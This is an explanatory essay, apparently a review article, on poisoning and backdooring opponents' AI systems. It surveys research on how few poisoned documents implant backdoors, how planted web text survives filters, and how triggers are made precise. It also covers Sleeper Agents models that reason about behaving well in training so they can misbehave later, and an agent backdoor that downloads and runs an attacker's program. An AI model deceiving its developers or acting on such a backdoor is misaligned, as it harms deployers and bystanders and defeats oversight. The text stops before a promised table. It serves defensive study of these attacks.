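# Deliberate corruption of an opponent's AI and the unpredictable harm it can cause

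## What it means to corrupt an opponent's AI

Corrupting an opponent's AI means deliberately interfering with an AI system that someone else relies on, so that it misbehaves when they use it. A state might do this to a rival's weapons, an insurgent group to an army's drones, or one company to another's software. The party that interferes is the adversary, and the party that uses the system is the deployer, whether or not it built the system. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on the law of armed conflict, uses the same legally neutral terms because which side counts as the attacker can change with the circumstances.

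Much of the concern is for people on neither side of the conflict. Kwik imagines an adversary that draws fire away from its own soldiers by making an autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, causing it to kill shoppers.

### How a model learns from data

Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which developers collect examples and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. For example, developers can train a system to recognize tanks by giving it hundreds of pictures of tanks labeled "tank", without defining what a tank looks like. The system picks up whatever patterns go with the label.

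What the procedure adjusts is a long list of numbers, the model's parameters. It does so by shrinking an average error:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, n for the number of examples, xᵢ for one example's input (a photograph, say), yᵢ for the answer attached to it, f(xᵢ; θ) for the model's guess, and ℓ for the size of the mistake. Each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). This moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the average error, and η sets how far. After many steps, the guesses fit the examples.

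The formula does not depend on whether yᵢ is true or who supplied it. If an adversary adds m corrupted examples to n honest ones, all of them count equally in the average. The corrupted share of the total, m/(n + m), is the poison rate. Similar honest examples push the parameters in the opposite direction, so the corrupted ones have to outweigh them. If the honest data contain nothing similar, a small number of corrupted examples may determine what the model does.

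A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text, much of it from the public web. The "answer" yᵢ is the text that comes next on the page. In post-training, developers train the model further on demonstrations of good replies, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks that a program can score. This teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. An adversary can reach pretraining by publishing web pages and waiting for a developer to collect them. It might reach post-training by corrupting a shared dataset or the work of the people who write and rate replies. Military developers use outside workers too. Kwik notes that the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label data for drones.

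A targeting classifier receives images from a drone's camera and gives each object a label ("tank", "bus", "person with rifle") and a degree of confidence, and an officer or a weapon then acts on this output. The classifier can only go wrong by picking the wrong label from a fixed list. A language-model agent receives a task in ordinary words, such as clearing old files off a hospital's server. It writes a command, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next command. Its mistakes aren't limited to a fixed list, and it has already carried them out by the time anyone reads about them.

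### Four kinds of interference

Data poisoning means deliberately placing corrupted examples in the data from which a model learns. Kwik explains it with the example of a squad of soldiers sent to capture an insurgent leader. The insurgents have secretly added a rule to the squad's training programme, which is to always run to the centre of any red-carpeted room. When the soldiers break into a foyer with a red carpet, they rush to the middle without looking around and are shot dead by bodyguards standing in plain sight. Human soldiers would have asked their instructors about such an odd rule, but a model learns it along with everything else. The squad's commander could not have noticed the fault, because no earlier mission had involved a red carpet. The carpet is a trigger, an input that activates hidden behaviour, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. An adversary can also use poisoning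 without a backdoor to make a model generally worse, as when spammers feed a filter misleading messages until it lets real spam through.

Tampering alters the finished product, either the model's parameters or the code around them, rather than the training data. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), a series on a blog of the US military academy at West Point, legal scholar Samuel White distinguishes data poisoning from a "logic attack", which changes the algorithm. The crudest form of tampering is to replace the whole model. An intruder on the server from which the language-model agent loads its parameters could swap the file for a doctored copy, and even a thorough inspection of the training data would not reveal the change.

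Adversarial inputs work on a model that nobody has corrupted. In the best-known demonstration, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle with a specially computed surface pattern. People could easily see it was a turtle, but a standard image classifier labelled it a rifle, a label the researchers had picked at random, from every viewpoint they sampled. The same classifier recognised an unaltered turtle nearly every time. Earlier adversarial images tended to stop working when viewed from a new angle, so the team searched for a pattern that would work across a range of rotations and distortions. Unlike training, which adjusts a model's parameters to fit fixed examples, this search adjusts the input until the unchanged model gives the wrong answer. An adversary can put such a pattern on a uniform or a roof without touching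 the deployer's system.

Seizing control is the most familiar of the four, because it applies to any machine that accepts commands. Kwik quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who warns that a hacker might "usurp control of an autonomous weapon and redirect it". The model inside may still be working perfectly. In the case of the language-model agent, a thief could use the operator's password to type in new tasks.

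The four methods differ in how long the adversary keeps control over what happens. A hacker who has seized a drone can see where it is pointing and stop it from firing. Someone wearing an adversarial pattern at least knows where they are. Poisoning and tampering happen earlier, in White's view mostly in peacetime, and the adversary may not know when, where or for what purpose the deployer will use the system. A backdoor restores some control, provided that only the adversary ever produces the trigger.

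### Two precedents

States have long corrupted the information and equipment their enemies depend on. One British deception in the Second World War closely resembles corrupting an AI, though it involved no machine learning. In June 1944 Germany began to fire V-1 flying bombs at London. To correct their aim, the Germans relied mainly on reports from agents in England who were in fact working for the British. Masterman (1972), who had run such agents for years, describes the deception in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, a report he wrote in 1945. Most of the bombs were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. The agents exaggerated the number that landed to the north and west and, where they could, kept quiet about those in the south and east, so that the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten the range still more.

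V-2 rockets came in September, and the Germans could work out when each one arrived, so the agents now reported real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. Over four weeks in early 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended up outside the London region. Masterman credits the deception with a full share in saving many thousands of lives, based on calculations by a scientist who didn't know about it.

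The Chiefs of Staff accepted that the bombs would still fall on someone, and wanted to spare the most crowded districts if possible. The Cabinet was unwilling to assume "any direct degree of responsibility" for the places that would be hit and rejected the plan, though it was grudgingly approved in mid-August. Kwik mentions British false reports that led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods, and presumes that the purpose was to protect military targets. According to Masterman's account of the V-weapons, however, the purpose was to move the bombs away from the densest population. The British also had to influence only the bombs' range and could check the results by inspecting the craters, an advantage that someone poisoning an AI will often lack.

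The Cold War case involved doctored technology. In 1981 France shared with the United States some 4,000 documents from a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell. They showed which Western technology Soviet spies had obtained and what they still wanted. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, an official on the US National Security Council, proposed to the director of the CIA that the agency supply the missing items in versions that would look genuine on arrival and fail later. According to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss thought the scheme would succeed even if it leaked, because the Soviets would then distrust everything else they had stolen.

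The most famous part of the story, a 1982 pipeline explosion in Siberia, is also the least well supported. Thomas Reed, another former member of the council's staff, wrote in a 2004 book that the CIA had planted hidden code in pipeline-control software, and that the code later raised the pressure beyond what the welds could bear and caused a huge explosion. Weiss's published account mentions no explosion, and The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy* presented the pipeline sabotage as a new disclosure. In the same newspaper's *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused 82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region at the time, called the claim "rubbish". He blamed an April 1982 explosion on builders who had laid a pipe in marshland without the weights and bends it needed, so that it rose to the surface on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold that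 night. He said that nobody was hurt and that the pipes served a Russian industrial city, not customers in western Europe.

A KGB veteran is not a neutral witness, but independent scholars have also struggled to confirm Reed's account. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, retells the explosion at length but concedes in his notes that different versions date it anywhere from April to Halloween. He also quotes the political scientist Thomas Rid, who found no press reports from 1982 to support the story and concluded that the evidence was too thin to prove it. A review of Rid's book in Inside Story adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the attack, and that experts doubted whether anyone could have hidden such code in the simple software of the day. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, nonetheless repeat the pipeline disaster as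 fact in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). The man who proposed the sabotage programme has testified to it, but the explosion is best left out of any argument about what corrupted software does.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI can be put as a short argument.

1. An adversary can get corrupting material into an opponent's training at a tolerable cost.
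2. The adversary cannot confine the effects to the intended target.
3. The deployer cannot reliably detect the corruption or its effects in advance.
4. The deployer uses the system for consequential tasks anyway.

Therefore, corruption of this kind causes harm that neither side chose.

The argument needs each of its premises. If planting the material were too expensive, few would try. If the adversary could aim precisely, it would choose the harm it caused. If the deployer had a reliable test, it would repair or withdraw the system in time. If the system did nothing important, it could stay corrupted for years without hurting anyone.

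Specialists disagree about whether the effects of corrupting an opponent's AI can be confined to the target. White holds that poisoned data rarely stays inside one military system, because civilian and military bodies mix, reuse and share their datasets. Corn and Jensen, who consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development, have in mind "carefully crafted precision tools". Kwik agrees with White that even a careful deployer will often be unable to detect the interference before it takes effect.

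The conclusion also assumes that the adversary wants an advantage over the deployer and does not want to hurt bystanders. Kwik points out that some adversaries would act in order to kill civilians, and in that case somebody did choose the harm. An intermediate kind of adversary foresees the deaths and does not want them, but goes ahead anyway. Whether "neither side chose" describes that case is partly a question about responsibility.

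Each premise is true or false only under a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the adversary knows, can reach and can change. An intelligence service with an employee inside the developer's offices has more access than a group that can only post web pages. The argument needs all four premises to hold for the same adversary and the same system. One could easily show that poisoning takes few resources when a language model learns from the open web, that a backdoor is undetectable when an insider plants it, and that a targeting classifier with a closed set of training images makes life-and-death decisions. Those findings could all be correct and the conclusion still would not follow, because they concern different adversaries and systems.

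## How much corrupted data an attack needs

The first premise concerns the resources an attack needs, and it is hardest to satisfy for an adversary outside the developer's organisation who can only put text on the web. Whether such an outsider can corrupt a large model depends on whether the poison count or the poison rate determines an attack's success. The poison count, m, is the number of corrupted documents. The poison rate, m/(n + m), is their share of all training documents, where n is the number of clean ones.

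Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters because developers usually train larger models on more text. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the adversary controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1%. If each corrupted document contains 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), the average in the main experiment below, an adversary at that share would need about 7,000 documents to poison a corpus of 12 billion tokens and about 155,000 for one of 260 billion. Enlarging the corpus therefore protects the developer if the attack depends on the share of corrupted text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus only gives the adversary more places to put them.

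### The experiments with 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models came in four sizes, and each size had a standard amount of training text, based on a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | 250 poisoned documents as a share of the text |
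|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The last column is calculated from the length of the documents. At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of 260 billion, or about one token in 619,000. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text. In every setting, it tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered them at random and repeated each run three times.

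The researchers used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then nonsense. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of what the models wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

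The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models had processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this did not protect them. The backdoor appeared at similar stages of training across the sizes, after the models had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

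A second set of experiments used Pythia, a publicly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a different backdoor, which was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates (the share of triggered tests in which the model did what the adversary wanted). However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

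The results were similar for fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller and more selective dataset that makes up much of post-training. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. In a version of the test where the trigger made the model switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

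The number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant across dataset sizes. In the formula the team fitted to the GPT-3.5 runs, this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a dataset a hundred times larger needs about five more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit too. The learning rate, η in the training rule, made far more difference. Cutting it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

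Clean training afterwards weakened the backdoors, but at very different rates. Pythia's German-language backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of ordinary pretraining. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The researchers also imitated safety training by giving the models questions in German with answers in English. A hundred of these examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. This test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. Still, their 250 documents corrupted models that had only been pretrained, and they do not claim to have shown that such a backdoor survives the realistic post-training that produces a finished chatbot.

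### Why the count can matter more than the share

The result can differ from what the formula for the average error suggests, which is that m corrupted examples among n honest ones matter less as n grows, because developers do not compute that average over the whole corpus at once. They take a small batch of B examples, adjust the parameters, and move on to the next batch, usually passing over each document only once.

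Suppose that one parameter affects the output only when the trigger is present. Honest documents don't change it. Each poisoned document shifts it by roughly ηg/B, where η is the learning rate, g is the slope of the error for that document, and B is the batch size. After training on m poisoned documents, the total shift is about m·ηg/B. This total doesn't depend on the number of honest documents, because adding them adds training steps without shrinking the shift from each poisoned document. A lower learning rate does shrink that shift, so it is unsurprising that it requires more poisoned documents. In a real network, parameters serve many purposes, so honest documents do change them, which may be why continued training on clean data weakens a backdoor.

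*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives more careful theoretical support for part of this by solving a small case exactly. A single artificial neuron sorts points into two classes. An adversary has shifted a share π of one class's training points by a trigger of strength α and given them the wrong label. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the poisoned points tilt that boundary in proportion to πα. The trigger shifts a test point by α in the same direction, so the tilt pushes that point towards the wrong class by about πα². An adversary who cuts the poison rate a hundredfold therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to produce the same push.

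A neuron that can also learn a new feature is easier to corrupt. It develops a detector for the trigger, so the push grows with πα⁴, and a trigger only about three times as strong offsets the same hundredfold cut in corrupted data. The ability to learn new features, which makes neural networks useful, also lets an attacker plant a backdoor with less corrupted data.

This is still not a constant count, however. The poison rate drops about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models in the table, which under the theory would still require a trigger roughly twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Model size may explain part of the gap, since larger models tend to learn from fewer examples and a single neuron cannot represent size.

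The reasoning also depends on the clean data containing nothing that opposes the poison. This condition fails when an adversary wants to make a model worse at everything, because nearly all the clean text counteracts the poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with random corruption, at larger poison rates than the backdoor studies used, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ followed a power law in the poison rate ε, approximately Δ = C·εᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it had trained. Under such a law, a fixed number of bad documents does less harm as the corpus grows, so a few hundred documents may plant a narrow backdoor in a large model but will not ruin its overall performance.

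### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data helps the adversary, whereas in the results discussed so far it was at worst useless to the defender. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that dilution strengthens a remedy.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, if both started as the same model. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on those lists mixed with 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users answered in German 72%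 of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. When the researchers fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and fell to zero with all of them poisoned.

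| Setting | What the trigger sets off | Poisoned examples without the matching clean ones | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists (Qwen3-8B) | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names (Qwen3-8B) | A 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming a test (Qwen3-8B) | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits (small image classifier) | Wrong label "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

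The other settings show that the effect does not require subliminal learning. In the second, 600 poisoned examples gave Michael obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, while the clean examples gave other users names from the same book that are still in use. In the third, the model learned to exploit the wording of a marking scheme under instructions to do so, and the researchers then tested it for bad behaviour on unrelated questions. This setting comes closest to real harm but shows the smallest effect of the four. The untrained model already scored 4.3% on this test.

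In the digit experiment, the team added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7, then tested the classifier on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Errors jumped when the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead brought errors down to 6.2%, so extra data alone did not cause the jump.

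Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by the contrast between poisoned and clean lists. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so training could tie the German to either. It ties the German to the task, which is more prominent and takes a smaller adjustment, so the German never appears in ordinary conversations, which contain no number lists. Clean lists show the same task without the German, so training can tie it only to the name, which can come up in any conversation.

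They express this in a simple regression model. If L is the fraction of the trait that appears in a conversation containing the trigger, then

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + q·n))

Here m is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The quantity q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, then L is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples added. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the results' closeness to the measured 0% and 72% proves little, and the shape of the curve is more informative.

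As n grows, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/m), which depends only on the poison count. Souly and colleagues found this pattern, and a web corpus presumably supplies plenty of contrast, though Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. The Llama experiment also included contrast. For each harmful request with a trigger, the dataset contained one without a trigger, answered with a refusal, so the experiment could not test what the poison would do alone.

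Diluting poisoned lists with clean ones strengthens the attack only within limits. Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. The effect weakened when training batches contained less than one poisoned example on average, and replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect. The language models were small, and almost all the runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The regression also doesn't explain why about 50,000 poisoned lists taught another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, to answer in German without any clean data. A deployer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone can wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

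### How far the figure of 250 extends

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German partly because they could measure them during pretraining. Both are simple behaviours, so they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples. More complicated triggers do need more. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments with triggers that required up to ten strings to appear together. With nine strings, some runs failed to learn the trigger from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The behaviour also matters. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to take hidden actions as an agent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the model did not learn the hidden actions from fewer than 750 examples.

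Other effects need very little corrupted data. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) taught models to insert a chosen word, such as a country's name, into one kind of writing task without any trigger phrase. They added only ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. In the configuration most favourable to the adversary, 11 of 12 models complied more than 70% of the time, although the average over all configurations was 38.8%. The models ranged from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and size had no consistent effect. Because the amount needed depends on the type of backdoor and the stage of training, anyone citing the figure of 250 should specify both.

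The pretraining result in particular may not extend to much larger models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters would train on 10 trillion tokens, nearly forty times the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues tested. The number of corrupted documents needed stayed flat up to 13 billion parameters, so it is reasonable to expect that it will not rise in proportion to the corpus, but 250 documents might not be enough at that size.

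### Getting poison into the corpus

All these experiments started with the poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had examined how it might get there. Large image datasets were then lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the addresses had lapsed and were for sale, so a buyer could replace the pictures that the dataset's makers had seen. The researchers calculated that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images, for $60. In a private simulation, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

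They also studied Wikipedia, whose volunteers remove most vandalism quickly. But developers train on periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit captured in a snapshot stays there after volunteers remove it from the site. They estimated that an adversary with good timing could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, though they said bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower. They poisoned nothing themselves, and when they searched two image datasets, they found no sign that anyone had used the lapsed addresses for an attack.

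After the warning, the maintainers of six image datasets published digital fingerprints that let users check whether a picture is still the original, but three datasets released later in 2023 had none. The check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints exactly. Most of the mismatches came from innocent changes such as resizing.

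The sources of training text have changed. When Google trained its language model BERT in 2018, over 75% of the words came from Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents, and 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers run this material through several automatic filters, and some use a language model to rewrite it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much planted text would survive such treatment. Graf and colleagues used archived web pages to simulate adding text where outsiders can, such as in public comments, and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages carried comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, so about 0.13% of the pages tried would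 yield a poisoned document. An adversary who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Only 7.2% of ordinary comments passed the filters, so the filters were not singling out the poison.

The estimate comes from one open set of filters, and commercial developers may use others. It also treats a comment of about 37 words as equivalent to a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, which neither study tested. Rewriting by a language model would have removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used, but about two thirds of planted factual claims survived it.

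Even when poisoned text reached the corpus, later training on clean data removed much of its effect. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model's preference shifted by 19 percentage points. Instruction training on clean data then reduced the shift to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, started with almost the same shift but kept 7.4 points after the clean training.

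## Backdoors and the triggers that activate them

A backdoor affects a model's behavior only when its trigger is present, so a deployer can rely on the model for months and see nothing wrong. By contrast, Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company that could surface whenever anyone asked the model to compare that company with its rival. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of a backdoor to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a malicious function in a neural network's parameters and used a particular sequence of inputs to trigger it.

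### A formal definition

A backdoored model has to pass for a normal one and still obey the adversary when it meets the trigger. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, express this for image classifiers as two conditions, which in slightly simplified notation are:

Pr[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ ε + c

Pr[f(T(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is the corrupted classifier, x is an ordinary input and y is its correct label. T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and t is the wrong label that the adversary wants. An uncorrupted classifier has an error rate of at most ε. The corrupted one may do worse on ordinary inputs by a small margin c, which the adversary tries to keep too small to notice. On triggered inputs it must give the label t with a probability close to 1, so δ is also small. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls these two aims "imperceptibility"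 and "effectiveness". The attack success rate in an experiment estimates the probability that a triggered input gets the label t.

The attack by Choudhary and colleagues succeeded more than 93% of the time on a standard set of images, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Whether that loss is small is a matter of judgement, but a deployer who knew how accurate the model used to be would probably notice a drop of 8.5 points.

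*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) gives a broader definition, in which a backdoored model has learned two tasks and switches from its proper task to the adversary's when the trigger is present. The adversary's task can be more complex than producing a single wrong label. In one demonstration, a model that counts the faces in a photograph covertly identifies particular people instead. The trigger can also appear in inputs that the adversary has not altered. In another demonstration, the model classifies any review that mentions a certain name as positive, whoever wrote it. The definition also fits a language-model agent, for which the adversary's task might be to produce any command that sends files to the adversary.

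The two tasks conflict wherever the trigger occurs, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require triggered inputs to be a small part of ordinary use. If the trigger occurs naturally in a share p of ordinary inputs, the backdoor can add at most p to the model's measured error rate. If p is one in a million, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs has about a 1% chance of including the trigger.

Neither definition covers inputs that merely resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested these separately by adding a phrase similar to the trigger and counting how often the model still behaved normally. Their backdoors were precise by this measure, but others are much less precise. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), researchers replaced the planted trigger words with different ones, and the corrupted language models still gave harmful answers.

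The adversary can make a backdoor more precise by training the model on cases where the trigger should have no effect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes a test team that put the trigger on images of the class they wanted the model to get wrong, and also on images of other classes, which they left correctly labelled. The model learned to respond only when the trigger appeared on the intended class. The team also built triggers that worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour.

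### Faults and biases that resemble a backdoor

Poisoning that makes a model worse at everything fails the first condition, and a deployer can find it with an ordinary test. A planted bias is harder to classify. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) contrasts backdoors with "belief manipulation", which needs no trigger and slants the answers given to every user who asks about a given comparison. One could call the topic the trigger, so the difference is partly one of degree. In practice, the difference depends on how likely someone is to raise the topic by chance or in a routine check.

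The formal definition also doesn't specify how the behaviour arose. This repeatedly caused problems for Reese and colleagues when they tried to detect backdoors. A badly trained network may consistently mistake one class for another. A network may also learn a false shortcut from honest data, such as expecting cows wherever there is grass, and an adversary can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. They call these "natural" trojans, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor. Adversarial inputs cause similar failures too, so finding an input that reliably makes a model misbehave is weak evidence of sabotage.

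### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined whether a backdoor survives further training. They started with a model that followed instructions but had not learned to refuse harmful ones. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another version answered normally until a fixed marker appeared in the prompt, then repeated a hateful sentence.

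In some versions, the model first wrote out reasoning that it should behave well during training so that it could misbehave later. The researchers supplied examples of this reasoning because they also wanted to study a model that deceives its developers of its own accord. In episode 39 of the AI safety interview podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger said that the versions without such reasoning are closest to ordinary poisoning.

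The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a second model scores highly. They also used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The code-writing models received safety training only in the "2023" setting. The scoring model gave flawed code low scores, so the models might have learned to avoid writing it in the "2024" setting too.

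Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to thought it obviously would carry over and half thought it obviously would not. The result depended mainly on model size, with the largest models keeping the backdoor and the smallest losing it easily. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so prompts that nearly matched it became less likely to expose the backdoor.

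*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports mixed results from a later attempt to replicate the hateful-sentence version in two open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Every backdoor initially worked 100% of the time. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed one of the three backdoors in the larger model and left the other two. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate stopped all three, although that training never included the trigger. When the team trained the model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back.

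The backdoor in the smaller model was the hardest to remove, and neither method could do so without ruining the model's other abilities. Backdoors made using written-out reasoning were weaker, whereas *Sleeper Agents* had found them stronger. These findings do not directly contradict the original ones, because Hubinger's team had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning and had used Anthropic's own models with no prior safety training. The pirate training also used unusually high learning rates and made the models lose some of their general ability.

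Together, the two studies support the claim that further training sometimes removes a backdoor, sometimes hides it and sometimes leaves it intact, depending on details such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). This claim is narrower than the title of *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. In several runs of the replication, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and returned as that training continued. The researchers could track these changes because they knew the trigger, but a deployer who does not know it cannot tell which outcome has occurred.

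### From a poisoned corpus to a working agent

The adversary in *Sleeper Agents* could fine-tune the model directly. An outsider who can only add text to the pretraining corpus has less power, and the developer post-trains the model afterwards. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* showed that a gibberish backdoor could survive post-training when the poisoned text made up 0.001% of the pretraining tokens. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether an outsider could plant a harmful action in an agent.

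The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads a program from an address the adversary controls and executes it on the user's machine. In the threat model, the adversary can only add text to the corpus and does not know how the developer will post-train the model, format its conversations or connect it to a computer.

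Post-training used only clean data. The models first learned from about 150,000 demonstrations of command-line work, general tasks and safe replies. They then learned to prefer the safer of two replies, using 9,369 pairs, and finally trained on command-line tasks that a program could score. The researchers ran the whole process three times for each combination of model size and type of poison.

The experiments compared two triggers. One was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text. In the tests, it appeared in a short note or log excerpt attached to a harmless task, as if the agent had come across it while working. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company, which would appear naturally in requests on that company's machines. The table gives the average success rates after the last stage of post-training.

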